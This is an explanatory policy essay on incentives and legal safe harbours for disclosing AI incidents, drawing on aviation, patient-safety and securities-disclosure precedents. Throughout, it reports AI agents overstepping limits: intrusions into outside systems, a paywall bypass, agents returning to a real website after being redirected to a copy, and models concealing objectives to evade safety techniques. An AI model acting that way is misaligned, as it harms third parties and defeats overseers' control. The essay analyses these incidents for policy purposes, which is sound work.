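On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

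The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful business practices. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. The practices they call unlawful include AI systems that improve themselves and the development of artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). To show that they were harmed themselves, the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work.

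Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and adds that OpenAI discovered it only days later. It then cites the Australian break-in and the false murder tip, which Anthropic had itself disclosed five weeks earlier. It also cites a case where Claude got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote counts.

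The complaint then quotes the leaders' own warnings. Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. The complaint also quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares, which says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks in such a document, so Anthropic could hardly have left the subject out.

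The nonprofits write that the companies "have been frank about where this leaves us as a society", and cite this as evidence that the companies know they are endangering the public. The nonprofits don't seek damages, but they ask for an order to stop building new models, which would hurt an AI company far more than most damages awards. That is an extraordinary request to make of one state court, and the nonprofits will have to connect incidents that did little harm to a danger that justifies stopping an industry. By 13 November no company had filed a response and the court had not ruled.

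Complying with both suits would be difficult, because the subscribers object that the companies agreed to slow down and the nonprofits object that the companies have not stopped. The plaintiffs found most of their material in essays, interviews, news stories and a securities filing, and neither suit depends on a confidential incident report. A legal shield for such reports would have left nearly all of this material available. But the suits show that plaintiffs will quote a company's candid statements about danger against it, and they could use a published near-miss report the same way.

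### Remedies with a track record

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), some of whose co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share information about risks, incidents and near misses with governments, independent experts and one another. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, whose researcher Asher Brass co-wrote the paper, summarises the legal side of the plan. Recipients could remove the developer's identity from damaging information. Developers might pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. If reporting became compulsory, the law would protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework" and punish them for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

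That phrase could be read in two ways. It might mean that nobody can sue a company for having sent a report, or that nobody can sue over the failure the report describes. Laws in other fields show how much depends on the choice:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What people can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Journalists and rivals obtaining the report | Demand it through a court, or use it to punish the company | California's exemption from its public records law |
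| Bar on use in court | A claimant using the report as evidence | Sue, using logs and witnesses | Patient-safety law of 2005 |
| Protection for sharing | Suits over the act of sharing | Sue over the original failure | Cyber-sharing law of 2015 |
| Reduced penalties | Part of the punishment | Claim compensation | Leniency for members of cartels |
| Conditional immunity | A penalty, if the reporter meets set conditions | Depends on who granted the immunity | The FAA's waiver for pilots |
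| Antitrust guidance | Uncertainty about what the authorities will prosecute | Bring a private antitrust suit | The 2014 statement on cybersecurity |

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is the most useful model for AI. Hospitals can send reports and analyses to approved patient safety organisations, and someone suing the hospital generally can't obtain these documents or use them as evidence. The documents stay protected when a hospital shares them in ways the act allows. The patient's lawyer can still obtain the medical record and other records that exist outside the reporting system. A judge can release the protected material for a criminal case, but only after examining it privately and finding that it is important and not reasonably available elsewhere. Hospitals may not punish an employee for reporting in good faith.

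Some state courts have held that hospitals can't use the act to withhold records that state law already requires them to keep. An AI law would need to settle this at the start, because a developer could otherwise try to make a compulsory incident report secret by sending a copy to a voluntary system. Hospital reporting also remained incomplete under the privilege. In 2018, about a decade after it became available, hospitals still missed about half of the harm to patients.

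The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, or defences against it, with one another or the government. Nobody can sue a company for sharing as the act sets out, and the act exempts such sharing from antitrust law and preserves any legal privilege. The act would help a developer that circulated the method its agents had used to break into a server, but it would be much less help to one explaining that it had set impossible tasks or that staff had misread an alarm, since neither is a sign of an attack or a defence against one.

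The act also isn't permanent. Congress let it lapse in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it through short extensions, the second of which ran only to 30 September 2026. A company would have to check whether the act was in force on the day it shared information. An AI exchange built on such an act might have to close whenever Congress failed to renew the law in time.

The 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, whose detailed rule is still unfinished, goes further in one respect by barring anyone from using a company's report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. So Congress has already accepted that a compulsory report can be inadmissible.

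The closest precedent for reduced penalties involves deliberate crime. The first company to confess to a cartel can escape criminal prosecution by the US Justice Department. If it also helps the victims by giving them useful evidence, it pays them only their actual losses instead of triple damages. But the programme depends on every member of the cartel fearing that another will confess first. A developer that finds an intrusion in its own logs has no accomplice to worry about, so it has much less reason to report in exchange for a reduction in a penalty it may never face.

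Antitrust guidance would be the quickest remedy. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They could say the same about AI incidents, and list topics that companies should keep out of these exchanges, such as prices and release dates. But the guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September. Only Congress can stop such suits. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said at a recent hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate. A narrower law for incident reports might meet less resistance, particularly if it excluded any agreement about the pace of development.

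### The difference between pilots and companies

The FAA's waiver for pilots covers inadvertent mistakes, and the pilot who strayed into the airspace around Monterey gained nothing by doing so. An AI developer, however, may profit from the choices that lead to a failure. Running a test without the best available monitoring can save time and money, and releasing a model a month earlier may win customers. If reporting a failure then cancelled the company's liability, the company would keep what it had gained while people outside the company bore the loss. It would also have less reason to spend money on prevention next time.

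The word "inadvertent" is hard to apply to a company. The misunderstanding behind Anthropic's intrusions looks inadvertent if nobody had reason to know better. OpenAI's on-call staff deliberately let their test continue in June, though nothing suggests that they expected a break-in. Others in the organisation had earlier decided not to use stronger monitoring on such tests. One failure can therefore include both an honest slip by an engineer and a calculated risk taken by people several levels above.

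A safe harbour could exclude cases in which someone with authority knew of the hazard and carried on. If it excluded only those cases, it would reward companies whose managers avoid finding out about hazards. The exclusion would also have to cover hazards that the company should have known about, and the law would have to define the monitoring required.

Airlines have never had general immunity from passengers' claims. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must pay up to roughly $200,000 in compensation for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, even without proof that it was at fault. It can avoid paying more only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely responsible. Because the airline owes compensation up to that limit whatever investigators find, it has somewhat less to lose when its staff explain their mistakes.

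Developers could likewise have to pay for the damage their agents do to outsiders, whether or not anyone was careless. Admitting carelessness in a report would then add less to what they owe. But unlike an airline, which can't hide a crash, a developer may be the only one who knows about an intrusion. If telling the victim meant automatically having to pay, some companies would be even more tempted to say nothing. This arrangement would work only if developers had a strong duty to keep logs and let outsiders check them.

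The best argument for protecting companies anyway is that victims may be better off learning of an intrusion, even with slightly weaker legal rights, than never hearing about it. The organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, so their right to sue would have been useless if Anthropic had kept quiet. The warning also helps other developers, who may prevent further intrusions.

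This is a good argument for giving something in return for reports, but it doesn't justify full immunity. The small firm with the wiped database did not agree to have its data used in an experiment, and it may need the money to recover. Sparing the developer a government fine doesn't hurt the firm, but cancelling the firm's claim would deprive it of compensation for the sake of a system that mainly benefits other people. Leniency for companies also carries the risk seen in Southwest's case.

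### Protecting the report and leaving the claim

A law for AI could shield a developer's report of a failure while leaving the developer responsible for what happened. If an agent affected a small firm's systems during a test that went wrong, the firm would get a prompt notice with the date, the systems affected and what the agent did. The firm could sue the developer, demand its logs and question its engineers under oath. It could not use the developer's confidential analysis of why the test went wrong, though its own expert could reach the same conclusion from the logs. The developer could send that analysis to other companies, an evaluator and the government without losing any legal privilege.

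This would make the firm's case slower and more expensive, because its expert would have to repeat work the developer had already done. The law could reduce the burden by requiring developers to preserve the logs in a usable form. It would also have to stop companies from hiding incriminating documents by attaching them to a report, and it could do so by treating ordinary records as the patient-safety act does.

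If the FAA's ban on using information derived from pilots' reports also covered AI companies, a regulator might have to prove that everything it found later came from another source, and a company could report early just to make an investigation difficult. A narrower promise to companies seems better. The regulator would not use the report itself as evidence, but could investigate any leads in it. It could also reduce the fine if the company had reported promptly, told the victims, kept its records and fixed the fault. A company that knowingly left out an important fact would lose these benefits.

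Individual employees could have much more generous terms than companies. A law could bar employers and regulators from punishing engineers for honest mistakes they report, with the usual exceptions for recklessness and crime. Victims would lose almost nothing, because their main claim is against the company, which has the money. This is also the part of aviation's system that transfers most directly to AI.

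GovAI wants governments to try out safe harbours. Starting with near misses would do the least harm, because no victim has a claim to lose. But if a developer reported a near miss, ignored it and later hurt someone, the victim could not use the report to prove that the company had been warned. The law could remove the protection when a company fails to correct a hazard it has reported. Some companies might then report only the hazards they were sure they could fix, but those reports would still be useful.

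## Reporting while competing

Even if the law kept a developer's analysis of a failure out of court, the developer might still prefer to say nothing, because customers may leave, investors may lose confidence, and rivals can learn from the failure without going through it themselves. Anthropic found its fourth intrusion by reviewing its own records, and the trade press covered the disclosure in Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). A company that never reviewed its records would have avoided that coverage.

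### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer finds in its logs that one of its agents entered a stranger's computer. If the developer discloses this, it will lose 10 in business. If it keeps quiet and nobody finds out, it loses nothing. If somebody else exposes the event, it loses 30, because it looks dishonest as well as careless.

If the chance of exposure is *p*, a company that stays silent loses 30 × *p* on average. A company that discloses loses 10, so disclosure is the better choice only if *p* is above one third. At a 10 per cent chance, the average loss from silence is 3, and a company that considers only its own losses will keep quiet. If five rivals could each save 8 by fixing the same fault, disclosure would be worth 40 to them, but the company that disclosed it would lose 10 and get none of that benefit.

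The result reverses if the victim is sure to notice the intrusion and identify the company. The company then loses 30 by staying silent and only 10 by disclosing.

A duty on all developers to disclose failures can change the costs of both exposure and disclosure. A fine of 20 for concealment raises the cost of exposure to 50, so disclosure costs less than concealment on average if the chance of exposure is above 20 per cent. The duty may also reduce the cost of disclosure. Suppose 6 of the original cost of 10 came from customers moving to rivals with apparently cleaner records. If the rivals have to disclose similar failures, those customers have less reason to move, and disclosure might cost only 4. But a company that expects its rivals to ignore the law will still expect to lose the 6.

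Access to rivals' reports gives companies a reason to disclose only if they must contribute to get it. Suppose rivals' reports are worth 8 to the developer, and an exchange shows them only to companies that send in their own. Disclosing then leaves the developer with a net loss of 2. If anyone can read the reports, the developer gets the 8 whether or not it contributes, so it has no more reason to disclose than before. NASA publishes its lessons for everyone, so it can't reward pilots with access, but they get the FAA's waiver instead.

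| Situation | Net cost of disclosing | Cost if exposed | Disclosure pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Fine of 20 for concealment | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| The same fine, and rivals disclose too | 4 | 50 | 8% |
| Only contributors see rivals' reports | 2 | 30 | 7% |
| Outsiders are certain to detect the event | 10 | 30 | 33%, and the chance is 100% |

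Real companies don't know these numbers, and money isn't their only motive. When Anthropic told the first victims about intrusions they had not noticed, it may have thought a leak was likely, but people there may also simply have thought the victims ought to know.

### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock markets must tell investors about risks that matter to the business. In the peer-reviewed study *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how often these companies' filings mention AI failures that are already public. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three quarters of the matches. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following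 12 months.

The companies identified the incident itself in only 4 of the 307 cases, or 1.3 per cent. In three more, they reported a legal consequence without properly describing the event. In 278 cases they gave only a general warning about the technology or the type of harm, and only 84 of those warnings covered both.

Two of the four disclosures involved large sums. Zillow took charges of about $304 million to close a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring of Cruise, its driverless-car unit. Companies disclosed none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors.

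To check for disclosures their search had missed, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found none. But the low figure does not show that companies broke the law. Many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, and a company may have explained an incident on its own website, which the study did not cover. The study also left out private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the database relies mainly on the press, the result is weak evidence about failures that only the company knew about.

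*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in a larger sample. Of 1,901 incidents, the companies involved had reported only 33, or 1.7 per cent, in their filings. But general warnings have become much more common. The share of incidents of a kind that the company had not warned investors about, either before the event or in its next filing, fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. The team used AI models to classify the incidents and filings, and a human who checked samples mostly agreed with the classifications.

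British companies show the same pattern. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used AI to classify 9,821 annual reports from listed companies, dating back to 2020. In 2025, 41.2 per cent of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed actual harm.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the form that American companies use to announce major events. Its examples include systematic model failures and errors that a company must remedy for many customers. All listed competitors would have the same duty to report, but, like the existing rule on cybersecurity incidents, the requirement would cover only incidents that matter to investors.

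A rule could instead require companies to publish their safety records. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. The filing's risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also says that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From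 Runaway AI*, 2026).

Nolan quotes a warning from Anthropic that misaligned behaviour in internal use could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls". By then Anthropic had already disclosed four intrusions by Claude into outside systems and the 20 visa applications, which closely resemble what it warned of. An investor who read only the warning would think the danger was still hypothetical. Anthropic is more direct about another problem, acknowledging that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

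The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic plays down the danger, mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. The filing's warnings are long, but he also points out that such filings are full of repetition. A long list of possible failures mainly protects the company from being sued, and other developers can't learn from it what actually went wrong.

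Selling shares can also encourage disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues note that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. Anthropic published its report on the visa applications and the false murder tip 17 days before its filing became public. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but the same news would have done much more damage if it had come out just after the sale.

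### Withholding evidence from rivals

METR's November study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers could not check much of the reasoning because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

If Anthropic has found ways for AI to do AI research faster, it has a better reason than embarrassment to keep them private. Publishing them would help its competitors and could also shorten the time everyone has to make the resulting models safe. Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower development, so the company would be acting inconsistently if it gave those methods away.

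But redacting this material also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it would have helped a rival. A company could use the same argument to withhold almost anything about its most advanced work. METR reduced the damage by telling readers that the most informative evidence was missing, so they know the published case is incomplete.

Competition is a much weaker reason for keeping accidents secret than for keeping training methods secret, since most lessons from accidents are about how to run a test, not how to train a stronger model. A company that wants to redact part of an incident report should have to explain how the passage would help a rival build a better model, rather than just avoid the same accident.

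### Pressure to disclose

Trajectory Labs' agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website in October 2026 after Trajectory gave them an impossible task and told them never to give up. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but the agents recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real one.

Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts on the same day. Trajectory admitted a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, the sort of detail about staff that OpenAI largely left out of its August report. Neely (2026) argues in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that no regulator made them do this, and that each behaved well because it was certain the other would publish. That is plausible, though he has only one case and concedes that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open.

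Epoch has proposed that testers get consent beforehand, monitor their tests and report fully afterwards. If most testers did this, a developer whose model misbehaved in an outside test could expect the public to hear about it. Google, for example, would have had less reason to wait for a newspaper's questions before disclosing Gemini's break-ins. But when a model fails in a developer's own tests, there may be no outsider involved who could publish the failure.

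Developers might also want a reputation for candour, which in theory could lead nearly all of them to disclose. If customers assume that a silent company is hiding a serious failure, a company with only a minor one gains by admitting it. The companies still silent then look worse on average, so the one with the next-smallest failure discloses too, and so on until only the worst are silent. Chincholikar and Chawla note that several things can interrupt this process, including uncertainty, managers' own interests and the value of the information to competitors.

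In AI especially, customers can't tell whether a developer that reports nothing found no failures or never looked for them, so they have little reason to penalise silence. If every developer regularly reported on its searches for failures, a company that refused would be easier to notice.

Insurers could help too. Neely points out that insurers funded Lloyd's Register to assess ships and Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical devices, long before governments regulated either. An AI insurer could require a developer to disclose past incidents before getting cover and then, without naming the developer, require other clients to fix the same fault. But insurers may have more influence over ordinary failures than over catastrophes, which may be too large for them to cover.

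One disclosure can also lead to another. Matias and Zhang observe that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. This helps the company that went first, because it no longer looks uniquely careless. It also makes disclosure easier for the others, as happened with Anthropic in July. But it is hard to get a company to go first, and OpenAI disclosed only after its victim had already announced the attack.

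### Why airlines don't compete on safety

Airlines compete hard on fares and routes, but large airlines seldom advertise that they are safer than their rivals. Fatal accidents are so rare that passengers can't easily compare good airlines, and one crash would ruin the claim. Advertising safety also reminds people that aircraft crash. An accident at one airline can make people nervous about flying with any airline, and can bring new rules for the whole industry, as the TWA crash did.

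An airline also gives up very little by helping a rival avoid an accident. Warning others about a confusing runway reveals nothing about the airline's fares or future routes. Every airline has to meet the regulator's minimum standards, so careful airlines have some protection against being undercut by those that skip maintenance. Nobody can hide a crash, so an airline gains little by keeping quiet about one.

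Weak competition may have helped at the start. The American government controlled domestic fares and routes until 1978, two years after NASA began receiving reports. But it also controlled them in 1974, when United's warning failed to reach TWA, so limiting competition was not enough to ensure that airlines shared warnings. Cooperation also continued after competition grew stronger. Since 2007, airlines have pooled flight data and safety reports in an FAA programme that MITRE runs. Each participating airline can compare itself with the industry average without seeing any rival's figures. In the worked example, a company gets this kind of benefit only by contributing.

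AI companies share some of these reasons. One developer's failure can cause trouble for the others, as when the White House responded to Anthropic's October report by demanding immediate disclosure from the whole industry. But many customers can switch to another model in minutes, and the failures so far have not scared people away from AI the way a crash can scare them away from flying.

Some AI companies also market themselves on safety. On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic describes its corporate structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. A company that presents itself this way has more to lose by admitting a failure, though it would lose even more if it were caught hiding one.

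AI differs from aviation most in what a failure report can reveal. An account of how a model escaped from a test may show how capable the model is, and developers compete mainly on capability. They also believe that a lead could be decisive, whereas no airline expects to win its industry by being a few months ahead. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves itself. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

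Governments could set minimum standards for tests and let inspectors check the logs, which would give AI companies some of the airlines' other reasons to cooperate. They can't easily make capability less valuable, so companies could start by sharing failures that reveal little about it, such as badly configured networks, excessive permissions and alarms that staff misunderstood.
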